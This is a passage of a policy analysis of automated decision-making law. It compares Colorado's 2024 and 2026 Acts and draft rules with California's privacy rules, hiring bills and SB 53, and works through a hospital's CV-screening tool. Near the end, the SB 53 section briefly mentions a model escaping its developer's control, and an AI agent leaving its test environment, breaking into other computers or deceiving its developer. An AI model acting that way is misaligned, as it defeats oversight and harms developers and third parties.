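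### What applicants learn before the decision

Before using the tool, the chain must give applicants a clear and conspicuous notice of its use, with instructions for getting more information. A prominent public notice near the point of contact is enough, such as a link beside the online application form.

The 2024 Act's notice would also have described the tool and its purpose. The shorter notice takes little effort to provide and is easy to overlook. An applicant with a disability would learn that software is involved but not what it measures, and so would find it hard to know whether to ask for an adjustment.

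The original Act would also have required the notice to mention any right to opt out of profiling under the Colorado Privacy Act. The 2026 Act drops this requirement, though the right still exists. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a company must honour an opt-out if the processing is solely automated or a human merely reviews it, but may refuse if a human is more closely involved and the company gives the person certain information. The 2026 Act does not specify how its duties fit with these rules. The opt-out may not help job applicants, because the privacy law mainly protects people acting in a personal or household capacity.

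### What the chain must send within 30 days

A rejection is an adverse outcome. So is an offer on materially worse terms than similar people get, if those terms are likely to limit the person's access to what is offered. Charging a tenant three times the usual deposit because a landlord's software marked them as risky would probably count, but charging a borrower slightly more interest might not.

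The chain would have to send each of the 240 applicants who scored below 70 a notice within 30 days of the decision. The notice must describe in plain language the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also explain the applicant's rights and give a simple way to request the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data it used.

The woman with a gap in her employment would learn that software had scored her CV and that the chain had interviewed only people who scored at least 70, which is much more than she would learn from a standard rejection letter. But she might not learn that the gap had lowered her score. The 2026 Act dropped the 2024 Act's requirement that the chain state the principal reasons for its decision. The Colorado Department of Law has proposed to restore that requirement by rule.

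### Correcting data and asking for a person

After an adverse outcome, the applicant can ask how to obtain her personal data and correct any that is wrong. She can have a two-year gap removed only if it is an error, for example because the tool misread a date. She cannot dispute her score of 62, because the Act does not require a company to correct opinions, predictions or scores.

She can also ask for meaningful human review. The bill is fairly demanding about who does this. The reviewer must:

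- have authority to change the decision;
- be trained for the task;
- look at the relevant primary evidence that is available, which here would include her CV;
- not default to the tool's output;
- have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors.

A recruiter who glanced at the 62 and confirmed the rejection would not meet this standard. The 2024 Act also offered human review on appeal, but the provision creating that right did not describe what a reviewer had to do.

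The weak point is that the chain must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. The 2024 Act required human review if technically feasible, and a person can nearly always read a CV. The new wording lets a company consider cost. If all 240 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, a trained person would need 40 hours, which seems reasonable for a hospital group. A retailer that rejected 50,000 people a year would have a better argument for refusing, even though its applicants would need a review just as much.

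The attorney general must clarify this by rule. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August 2026 draft would presume that review is required when a company severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need. Companies would have to acknowledge a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, using an independent reviewer if feasible. They would also have to suspend the adverse outcome during the review if possible. Otherwise, an applicant could win her review after someone else had taken the job. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, notes that employers would also have to suspend the outcome, where possible, while they corrected wrong data.

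Even a good review deals with only one application. The reviewer might decide that she deserves an interview, but the Act would not require the chain to change the cut-off or the firm to change how the tool treats gaps in employment.

### Hospitals, insurers, lenders and schools

The 2026 Act makes accommodations for several industries. Holland & Knight (2026) described these accommodations as absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 Act. Some remove much more of the Act's requirements than others.

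Health care has the widest exemption. Most of the Act does not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to contractors that provide services to them. HIPAA covers health insurers, hospitals and doctors, but a health-care provider is exempt only if it operates from a location in Colorado. Exempt organisations must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. If they use ADMT to decide who gets financial assistance, they must also explain its role and how to request a correction or, where applicable, a human review. Medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees are also exempt.

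But the HIPAA exemption does not cover employment, so the hospital chain has all the duties when it screens nurses and very few when it uses software to decide which patients get a treatment.

Insurers subject to Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms count as complying with the Act in their insurance business, much as they did under the 2024 Act. Other insurers must send the notice after an adverse outcome. The Act still applies in full when any insurer hires staff.

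A lender that already sends a notice under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act need not send a second one if the first also contains what Colorado requires. (Davis Wright Tremaine's summary mentions an Equal Employment Opportunity Commission notice here, but the bill names the credit statute.) The lender can meet Colorado's notice requirements by adding a few lines to its usual letter, but it must still offer correction and human review, so the exemption is narrower than some summaries suggest. Because federal law already requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, a rejected borrower may be better informed than a rejected job applicant.

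Schools and universities may use the procedures they already have under the federal law on student records, as long as those offer a reasonable way to request correction and reconsideration.

The 2026 Act drops the exemption that the 2024 Act gave some small businesses. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, confirms that the new law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported that the law has a similar exemption for employers with 40 or fewer employees, but it advised readers to check the bill, which contains no such exemption. The change affects small companies less than it might seem to, because the 2024 Act mainly excused them from the risk programme and the impact assessment, which are no longer required of anyone.

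### Who pays when the tool discriminates

The 2026 Act does not define algorithmic discrimination or prohibit discrimination. It leaves the prohibition to existing law, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and sets rules for dividing the liability.

Suppose the rejected woman sues under that law and wins $100,000. The court must allocate fault between the software firm and the hospital chain. If it found the firm 40% at fault for penalising gaps and the chain 60% at fault for adopting the cut-off without checking its effects, the firm would owe $40,000 and the chain $60,000. The Act does not create joint and several liability, so unless existing law provides otherwise, she could not collect the firm's share from the chain if the firm went bankrupt. The August 2025 negotiations had failed over this issue.

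The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. If the chain had used a tool meant for scheduling shifts to choose whom to interview, only the chain would be liable. But the Act does state that a developer can be liable in such a suit. This could be important because a software firm is not the applicant's employer and might otherwise have argued that employment discrimination law did not apply to it.

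A software contract may contain an indemnity clause, in which the customer promises to cover the developer's legal losses. The Act voids such a clause to the extent that it covers a party's own discriminatory acts. The clause still protects a developer that supplied the required documents if the customer used the tool for an unintended purpose. Both sides may still buy insurance. Holland & Knight advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

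The 2026 Act removed the 2024 Act's duty of care, along with its presumption of reasonable care and its affirmative defence. It also provides that compliance is not a defence under any other law, so the chain could send 240 compliant notices and still lose a discrimination case.

### One enforcer and a 60-day cure

As under the 2024 Act, only the attorney general can enforce the duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. If the chain sent none of its 240 notices and a court counted each missing notice as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $4.8 million.

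The chain would usually get a chance to avoid this. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, he must send a notice of violation and wait 60 days before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Until this cure period ends on 1 January 2030, a company that forgot to send its notices can probably escape a penalty by sending them late, though late notices will not help applicants much if the jobs have already been filled. After that date, the attorney general may sue without warning.

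From January 2028, the attorney general must report to the legislature every year on how many cases he has brought and how many cure periods he has offered. This duty is in the same subsection as the cure period and ends with it, so the Act guarantees only two reports, in 2028 and 2029. They will be the best evidence of whether the law is working, and legislators will have little information if they consider restoring the cure period in 2030.

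The Act provides $46,190 for enforcement and related work in the 2026–27 budget year, on the assumption that the attorney general's office needs 0.4 of a full-time post. The law will be in force for only half of that year, but the amount is still very small for a statute that covers seven areas of life and companies of every size. Such a small budget may force the office to be selective. It has announced that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

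### Retreat or refinement

The table compares the two Acts.

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 Act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None | Dropped |
| Checks by deployers | Risk programme, impact assessments, yearly review for discrimination | None | Dropped |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None | Dropped |
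| Telling people they are dealing with AI | All consumer-facing AI, unless obvious | Not in this Act; a separate chatbot law covers conversational AI | Mostly moved |
| Developer's documents | Foreseeable risks, bias tests and safeguards | Known risks, intended uses, data categories, instructions | Kept, but reduced |
| Notice before the decision | Purpose and description of the system, contact details, any opt-out | Public notice that the deployer uses ADMT | Kept, but reduced |
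| Explanation afterwards | Principal reasons and the system's contribution | The tool's role, within 30 days | Reasons dropped, deadline added |
| Correction of data | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, with standards for the reviewer | Kept, but changed |
| Technology covered | AI systems | Most software that computes an output about a person | Widened |
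| Part the output must play | Able to alter the outcome | Affects the outcome | Narrowed |
| People protected | Colorado residents | Also people elsewhere seeking opportunities in Colorado | Widened |
| Small deployers | Exempt from some duties | No exemption | Widened |
| Notice of updates to the tool | No general duty | Developer must tell deployers | Added |
| Liability between companies | No rule | Divided by fault; some indemnity clauses void | Added |
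| Cure period | None, but a defence for companies that cured their own violations | 60 days, until 2030 | Added |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Kept |

The 2026 Act does not require anyone to tell people that they are dealing with AI. However, House Bill 26-1263, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires chatbot operators to disclose that users are talking to AI, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

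EPIC presents the 2026 Act as a retreat. Its most serious objection, that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements, is correct. It also objects that many industries likely to use these tools are exempt. This is right about health care but weaker for insurers, which had a similar exemption before. Finally, EPIC objects that people cannot sue, which is true, but the 2024 Act did not let them sue either.

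According to PYMNTS, Mintz's analysis describes the Act as a refinement that widens the range of technology covered and obliges companies to govern their tools. The table supports the claim about technology, and the Act also protects more people and covers small companies more fully. But PYMNTS also says the new framework requires organisations to assess potential harms, and the bill contains no such duty. The Act requires little more than posting a notice before a company uses a tool, though a company might want to assess harms anyway to protect itself from a discrimination suit.

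The law still applies to a wide range of decisions, but it no longer includes most of the duties that came before a decision. The change is fairly small for an individual who wants to know why a company turned her down. She loses the statement of reasons, unless the attorney general restores it, and gains a deadline and a better-defined review. The change is much larger for a group. Under the 2024 Act, the chain's yearly review for discrimination should have led it to compare the pass rates of men and women, which were 50% and 30% in the hiring example. Under the 2026 Act, the 140 rejected women and 100 rejected men could each receive an accurate notice, and some could have a careful review, without anyone comparing the two pass rates.

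A lawsuit might reveal bias in the software. The notices could make lawsuits more likely, because rejected applicants will know that software scored them and can find out who made it. Developers may then start testing for bias to limit their share of the damages. That would achieve part of what the duty of care was meant to do, but only if enough people sue.

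## Which decisions count: the attorney general's rules in Colorado

Under the 2026 Act, applicants have rights only if a tool materially influenced the decision about them. The legislature left much of the meaning of "materially influence" to Attorney General Phil Weiser, allowing but not requiring him to clarify it through "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". It did require him to write rules on correction, human review and the notice after an adverse outcome.

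The Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page lists 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the required rules. His office, the Department of Law, collected informal comments until 13 July 2026 and filed a draft on 11 August. It planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September but did not release this interim draft until 6 October, only 20 days before the public hearing on 26 October. The department does not appear to have published final rules by early December, so the interim draft may still change.

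### A trivial factor or a minor one

The Act excludes an output that was only a "de minimis" factor, meaning one too small to matter. The Colorado Department of Law offered two definitions of the term and asked the public to choose between them in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published with the August draft.

Under the lower standard, a factor is de minimis if its impact on the outcome was trifling, trivial or incidental. A factor with a greater impact can count even when other factors mattered more. Under the higher standard, a factor is de minimis unless it was a substantial factor. A company may therefore disregard an output if other information played a significantly larger role.

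Suppose the hospital chain bases 80% of an applicant's marks on an interview and 20% on the CV tool's score. The Act would apply under the lower standard, because 20% is not trivial. Under the higher standard, the chain could argue that the interview played a significantly larger role, so the Act does not apply.

The higher standard seems hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "de minimis". It also reuses the phrase "substantial factor" from the 2024 Act, but to almost the opposite effect, because the old test would have covered the 20% score.

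Business groups preferred the higher standard. SIFMA (2026), the trade association for securities firms, backed it and asked the department to strengthen it. Crenshaw (2026) asked for it on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business federation, in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, writes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the choice could decide whether the Act covers some common recruiting tools.

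Under either standard, the Act excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A program that shortens each CV to five lines would probably fall outside the Act, even though the recruiter might never learn what it left out.

### How Rule 6.1 works

The department chose the higher standard for the interim draft, according to Crenshaw (2026), in the Chamber's letter for the October hearing. Rule 6.1 adds a presumption, which means that the attorney general would not have to prove what went on in a recruiter's mind. The August wording, which was the same for both standards, has four steps:

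1. The output limits the options, sets a threshold, or produces a rank, score, recommendation, prediction or similar inference.
2. It concerns the person whom the decision is about.
3. The decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, or the company used it to screen what the decision-maker saw.
4. The decision was consistent with it.

If all four are true, the rule presumes that the output materially influenced the decision, and the company has to show otherwise. Under the lower standard, it could show that the recruiter recorded a judgement before seeing the score, never looked at it or decided against it. It could also show that some other documented cut-off, such as a minimum grade average, had settled the matter. Under the higher standard, the evidence would be that the recruiter:

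- independently analysed substantial other information;
- reached a decision consistent with that information;
- had authority to make the decision;
- knew the subject well enough to judge.

According to Crenshaw's letter, the interim draft's grounds for rebutting the presumption include independent review, consistently applied cut-offs and "other contemporaneous evidence". The draft therefore did not adopt the August version of the higher standard unchanged. Businesses got the definition they wanted and at least one of the lower standard's ways to rebut the presumption.

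In a hypothetical case, a recruiter opens the file of the woman with a gap in her employment and sees her CV beside her score of 62. He reads the CV carefully, decides that she has too little intensive care experience, and rejects her. He would have done the same without the score. All four steps are met, so the presumption applies.

The chain would struggle to rebut it under the lower standard, because the recruiter saw the score first and recorded nothing beforehand. The chain would probably succeed under the higher standard, because the CV is substantial information that supports the rejection, and the recruiter had the authority and knowledge to decide. If it did, the woman would have no right under the Act to an explanation or a review.

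| What the recruiter does | Lower standard | Higher standard, as in the interim draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the CVs that scored 70 or more | Act applies to those below 70 | Act applies to those below 70 |
| Gives the score 20% of the marks and an interview 80% | Act applies | Act probably does not apply |
| Reads the CV and score together and independently agrees with the score | Act probably applies | Act probably does not apply |
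| Records a rejection based on the CV, then sees a low score | Act probably does not apply | Act probably does not apply |
| Rejects everyone without a nursing licence, whatever their score | Act probably does not apply | Act probably does not apply |

If the recruiter's judgement was independent, the woman loses little. But seeing a score of 62 may have made him read her CV more critically, and neither he nor the chain could tell afterwards whether it had. The lower standard would have given companies a reason to hide the score until the recruiter had written down a decision. The higher standard mostly removes that reason. It also moves Colorado closer to California, where, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, a decision can fall outside the rules if a person with enough knowledge and authority analyses the output and other relevant information.

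The chain is also the first to apply the test to its own decision. If it concludes that the score did not matter, it sends no notice, and the woman has little reason to complain to the attorney general.

### Objections to the presumption

The Chamber welcomed the higher standard but wanted the department to delete the fourth step. Crenshaw argued that the step confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who agrees with an accurate tool triggers the presumption every time. The letter also warned that the rule would weaken the incentive to have people review decisions at all.

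This argument has some merit. The Act requires that an output affect the outcome, and a decision can agree with an output without being affected by it. But the Act expressly permits presumptions, and the recruiter in the example could rebut this one. The main burden on the chain would be keeping a record of how he decided. The Chamber would instead make independent review part of the basic test, so the attorney general might have to prove that a recruiter had not read a CV properly. The attorney general's office has only 0.4 of a post for this law and could rarely prove that.

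Two other requests would narrow the Act further. SIFMA asked the department to recognise that automated sorting of cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. The Chamber asked it to exclude simple threshold checks and "if-then" rules because they involve no discretion. But the Act defines ADMT by computation and does not require discretion, so the department might not have the power to exclude them.

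Consumer advocates thought the rules were too weak. EPIC (2026) joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, in July to ask the department to close loopholes in the Act itself. In October the three groups called the proposed ADMT rules a positive step but objected to some provisions. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". The objection applies well to the higher standard, because a company can meet much of it by describing how diligent its own recruiters are.

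### Which outcomes, and whose duty

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives a broad range of examples of adverse outcomes. They include closing a current account, sending an overdue credit card debt to collections and offering a student a scholarship for half the tuition when it could have covered all of it. In another example, a landlord asks for a $2,500 deposit on a flat for which other tenants paid between $1,500 and $2,500. The Act counts worse terms only if they are likely to limit access, and the example doesn't explain why this deposit would.

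The department also asked who should owe the duties when an outside company runs the tool. Suppose a staffing agency scores the CVs and sends the hospital chain a shortlist. The Act does not explicitly address this arrangement. The department asked whether the chain should remain responsible for everything, whether the agency should have to help, and whether the agency should send the notices if it is the one dealing with applicants. Without a clear rule, the chain and the agency could each claim the other was responsible.

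The department also asked about the Act's limit to known risks, specifically whether developers should have to disclose any tests and their results, or state that they had done none. Such a rule would not require the software firm to test its tool, but if the firm hadn't tested it, a hospital chain would at least find out before buying.

### Naming sources and disclosing scores

The August draft would require a company, on request, to name every source of the personal data its tool used, such as data brokers, courts, social media companies, schools and former employers. If the company bought the data from a broker, it would also have to name the original source.

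The department kept this requirement despite business objections, and apparently strengthened it. Crenshaw reports that the interim draft presumes a deployer knows where its vendors and data brokers got their information. The Chamber called this infeasible for companies with many suppliers and asked that they be allowed to report only categories of source, such as "public records". It argued that the Act would not mention categories if companies had to name every source.

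That argument is weak, because the Act refers to the "types, categories, and sources of personal data", which lists sources separately from categories. The practical objection is stronger, since a hospital chain may be unable to make a broker reveal its suppliers. The Chamber's fallback was to require disclosure only of the source that supplied the data directly. This would give the applicant somewhere to start, but she might have to ask several companies in turn to find the one that made the mistake.

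Scores caused a similar dispute. Under the August draft, the rejection notice would have to state any score that was a principal reason for the outcome, and the applicant could request the score and all the information the tool held about her. The interim draft still treats scores, ranks and predictions as personal data that a company must hand over on request, but it now confirms that applicants cannot have them corrected.

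The Chamber wanted companies to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, arguing that the scores themselves could help people commit fraud or reverse-engineer a valuable model. One score would reveal very little, but if many of the 240 rejected applicants pooled their scores and data, they might work out how heavily the tool penalises gaps in employment. Such pooling is a real commercial risk for the software firm, but it is also one of the few ways applicants could discover a biased pattern. The fraud argument is less persuasive because the Act already excludes much fraud prevention.

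The interim draft also covers relevant data that the company does not hold. The company would have 15 days to list every third party that has the data, what kinds of data each one holds, and how to make a request to each. The Chamber asked for 45 days and for companies to have to identify only their direct supplier.

### What the human reviewer must do

Under the August draft, a company that refused a review as commercially unreasonable would have to prove that claim with specific evidence. Relevant factors would include the harm to the person, whether that harm was reversible, the company's size and the cost. A retailer that rejected 50,000 applicants could not justify refusing reviews by that number alone.

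The draft would also bar the reviewer from using ADMT and senior managers from steering the result. The reviewer would have to give the applicant specific reasons, and the company would have to keep a written justification and a record of the available evidence.

The reviewer would look at different things depending on what may have gone wrong. If the tool misread a date on the woman's CV, the chain could fix the error and run the tool again. If the tool used the wrong factors, the reviewer would probably have to read further evidence from her, such as an explanation of the gap.

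One of the department's examples weakens this. A shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer ends the review after checking that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence. The hospital chain could likewise end its review after confirming that the tool had produced the 62 as designed. The woman could object that the gap should not have been penalised, but only if she knew that it had lowered her score.

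A useful review depends on the explanation that comes before it. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, made this point in a comment on the interim draft, and Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises the comment. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can challenge the record or how the employer applied its rule.

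The August draft would restore the statement of principal reasons and require it to be specific. A company that could not explain how its tool had influenced the decision would be in breach. If the final rules keep this provision, companies will have a strong reason not to buy tools whose results they cannot explain.

The Chamber objected that the interim draft's review rules were still too prescriptive, arguing that the Act requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. The Act also requires the reviewer to consider the evidence and not default to the tool's output.

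### The start date and the enforcement promise

At the October hearing, technology, banking and other business groups complained that they had little time to prepare and that the rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wanted at least 12 months after publication before the rules applied or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. It also asked for an estimate of compliance costs, which the department had not provided.

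The department kept 1 January 2027 as the date the rules take effect. It may have had little choice, because the legislature set the same date for the Act. Delaying only the rules would have left companies with the same statutory duties and less guidance on how to meet them. The law firm Davis Polk reads the Act's start as conditional on the attorney general finishing the required rules in time. But the department's page lists the date without any condition, so waiting would be risky for a company.

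Instead of offering a delay, the department promised in a cover letter to the interim draft that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use appropriate discretion while companies came into compliance. The Chamber objected that this does not bind future enforcement decisions, and it is right, because the letter is not part of the rules. Crenshaw notes that the letter gives no definition or examples of such violations. Weiser could sue over a careless violation, and the company probably could not use the letter as a defence. The Chamber asked him to put the policy in Rule 1, which would give companies something firmer to rely on.

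The promise may also add less than it seems to, because the cure period already protects most companies that make an honest mistake. The letter would mainly help a company whose mistake cannot be cured, such as a failure to keep records, or one that loses the cure period by innocently repeating a mistake.

Much will depend on the next attorney general. Colorado limits attorneys general to two consecutive terms, and Weiser's second ends on 12 January 2027, 11 days after the Act takes effect. The winner of the November 2026 election, who takes over that day, would generally need another public rulemaking to change the final rules, but could abandon the enforcement promise immediately.

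## Opt-outs and frontier-developer duties: California

California has never passed a broad law like Colorado's 2024 Act. Its general rules on automated decisions come from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which voters created in 2020 to write and enforce rules under the state's consumer privacy law. The legislature sets the duties on frontier developers, and those duties have grown. The CPPA, however, cut back its rules before adopting them, much as Colorado cut back its Act.

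### Which businesses and tools the privacy rules cover

The rules apply only to businesses that the California Consumer Privacy Act covers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business is covered if it meets any one of three thresholds: annual revenue above about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. The privacy act excludes nonprofits, so a nonprofit hospital chain would have no duties to applicants under these rules, although Colorado's 2026 Act would bind it. But the privacy act protects job applicants and employees, whom Colorado's privacy law mostly excludes.

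From 1 January 2027, a covered business has duties if it uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to make a significant decision, which means a decision to provide or deny someone financial services, housing, education, work or health care. The definition omits insurance and government benefits. It also omits most decisions that only give someone worse terms, so a landlord whose software tripled a tenant's deposit would probably owe no notice in California.

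The definition of ADMT excludes many more tools. Faegre Drinker (2025) quote the final text, under which the technology must "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces it by using the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
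- have authority to make or change the decision.

If the hospital chain's software rejects everyone who scores below 70, it is ADMT. It is still ADMT if a recruiter approves the list of rejections without opening the CVs, because he has analysed only the scores. But if a trained recruiter with authority to decide reads each CV along with its score, the rules don't cover the tool, even if he agrees with the score every time.

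A company can therefore avoid the rules by having someone read the applications. At ten minutes each, the 400 CVs would take about 67 hours. A proper reading before the decision is probably worth more to an applicant than an appeal afterwards, so this is not obviously a loophole. However, the chain itself judges its recruiters' reading, as it does in Colorado.

### Notice, access and the opt-out

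A business that uses ADMT must give notice by the time it collects the personal information that the tool will process. The notice must explain which categories of information affect the output, how the business uses the output, and what part, if any, a human plays. It must also describe the rights to opt out and to get information about the tool, state that the business may not retaliate, and explain how the business would make the decision for someone who opts out. This is far more than Colorado requires at that stage.

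After the decision, Colorado's rules favour applicants more than California's, because the chain must send an explanation to everyone it rejects. In California, the woman with a gap in her employment has to ask for one. If she does, the chain must tell her the tool's purpose, how it processed her information, her score of 62 and how the chain used it. The explanation must also cover the tool's parameters, so she has a fair chance of learning that the gap counted against her. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the ADMT rules do not mention correction, though the privacy act includes a separate right to correct data.

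The opt-out is the main right that Colorado's 2026 Act lacks. An applicant could tell the chain not to use the tool on her, and the chain would have to assess her another way, probably by reading her CV. But a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably prefer appeals, because only people who are turned down have a reason to use them.

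Under the broader hiring exception, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess someone's ability to perform, for a hiring or admission decision, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A similar exception covers assigning work and setting pay. The hiring exception seems meant for tools like the CV tool, so applicants would have rights only to notice and access.

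But the exception has a condition about discrimination, so a chain that has never compared men's and women's pass rates cannot be confident that it qualifies. This gives employers in California a reason to test their tools, but a weak one, because the chain would lose nothing unless someone discovered a disparity.

### Risk assessments

The agency's regulations also require risk assessments, which Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* treats as one of their three main parts, along with ADMT and cybersecurity audits. A business must complete one before it uses ADMT for a significant decision, and before certain other uses of personal information, such as selling it. For ongoing uses that began before 2026, it has until the end of 2027.

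The assessment weighs the benefits of the processing against the harm it could do to people's privacy, and a business may consider unlawful discrimination as one of those harms. The business must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. It must also send the agency summary information, starting in April 2028, and provide the full assessment on request.

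California's assessment is close to the impact assessment that Colorado repealed. Colorado's would have been yearly and specifically about discrimination, while a California business could write mostly about data security and retention. But California's assessments are less likely to sit unread in company files, since the agency will at least know they exist.

### How the agency narrowed its drafts

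The November 2024 draft of the rules was much broader. CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) defined ADMT to include technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that its output was a key factor in the decision. Under that draft, the recruiter who read the CV and the score together would have been using ADMT if the score was a key factor in his decision. The draft also applied the ADMT rules to some profiling for advertising and to the training of certain systems, and its list of significant decisions included insurance and essential goods.

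CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, argued that the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions and that the agency was exceeding its authority. Voters had told the agency to write rules on access and opt-outs for automated decision-making but had not defined that term, so the agency's authority could be read broadly or narrowly.

The CPPA chose the narrow option. It changed the definitions of ADMT and "significant decision" and deleted those of "artificial intelligence" and "behavioral advertising", explaining in its final statement of reasons that they were no longer necessary. Some commenters feared that companies would claim to be exempt by describing their algorithms as AI. The agency disagreed in its replies to comments, because the rules cover any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making. It was right, and deleting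 "artificial intelligence" took very little protection from applicants, far less than removing "substantially facilitate" did.

The board approved the rules unanimously on 24 July 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*. IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reported that hundreds of comments on the May draft had produced few further changes. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member, told colleagues that "nothing is written in stone" and that they could revisit anything unworkable. The agency could also restore the wider definition through another rulemaking, without a legislative vote.

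### Hiring tools and the bills on automated decisions

An employer that falls outside the privacy rules may still be subject to California's employment discrimination law. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in effect since October 2025, expressly apply that law to automated systems, including those that only assist a human. They give applicants no right to notice or an opt-out, but they confirm that an employer can be liable for a tool's disparate impact, require it to keep the relevant records for four years, and make its bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence. An applicant can sue after first complaining to the state. This law may help the woman in the example more than the privacy rules would, provided she finds out that a tool scored her.

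Legislators tried to go further with Senate Bill 7, which unions called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have regulated employers' use of automated systems in hiring, discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would apply even to innocuous tools. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower successor, SB 947, which bans employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data, according to its co-sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). By then the bill had lost its appeals process, its right to sue and its coverage of contractors, as Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026) recounts, and it does not protect job applicants.

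Assembly Bill 1018, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was California's closest equivalent to Colorado's 2024 Act. It would have placed duties on both developers and deployers of systems used for consequential decisions, including impact assessments and bias checks. It would also have let people correct and appeal decisions, with errors fixed within 30 days, as LAist reported. Bauer-Kahan held the bill back in September 2025, just before the legislature adjourned, after the technology industry objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025).

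The Senate took the bill off the inactive file on 21 August 2026. FastDemocracy (2026), a bill tracker, shows a further amendment on 28 August and no final vote. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that the bill missed the end-of-session deadline and is dead. The association had opposed the bill through a coalition, and the August amendments exempted organisations regulated under HIPAA. California's legislature, which has passed more AI laws than any other, has therefore twice failed to pass the kind of law that Colorado was repealing.

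### SB 53: companies publish their own safety rules

California first tried to regulate frontier developers with Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, writing that it could hold back innovation at large companies, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He then convened a group of researchers, and their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out a framework for regulating frontier models that emphasized transparency.

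Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built SB 53 on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it;
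- publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days;
- send that office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally;
- give employees an anonymous channel for raising safety concerns.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. (AB 2013, a separate law that xAI has challenged in court, makes developers of generative AI publish summaries of their training data.)

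SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework contains, then requires the company to follow it. This could discourage ambitious promises, because a developer breaks the law if it skips extensive testing it promised, but may comply if it promises only a little testing and does it. Still, the requirement gives legal force to documents that several companies had previously published voluntarily and could change or ignore.

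Whistleblower protection is also limited. A July 2025 draft covered employees and contractors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The final law protects only employees who assess or manage critical safety risks, so it may not help an engineer on another team who notices a problem.

Another gap in SB 53, which became important in 2026, is that the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A developer therefore might not have to report an AI agent that left its test environment and broke into another company's computers, unless the incident met another part of the definition, such as the agent deceiving its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk.

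### Independent verifiers and the September 2026 order

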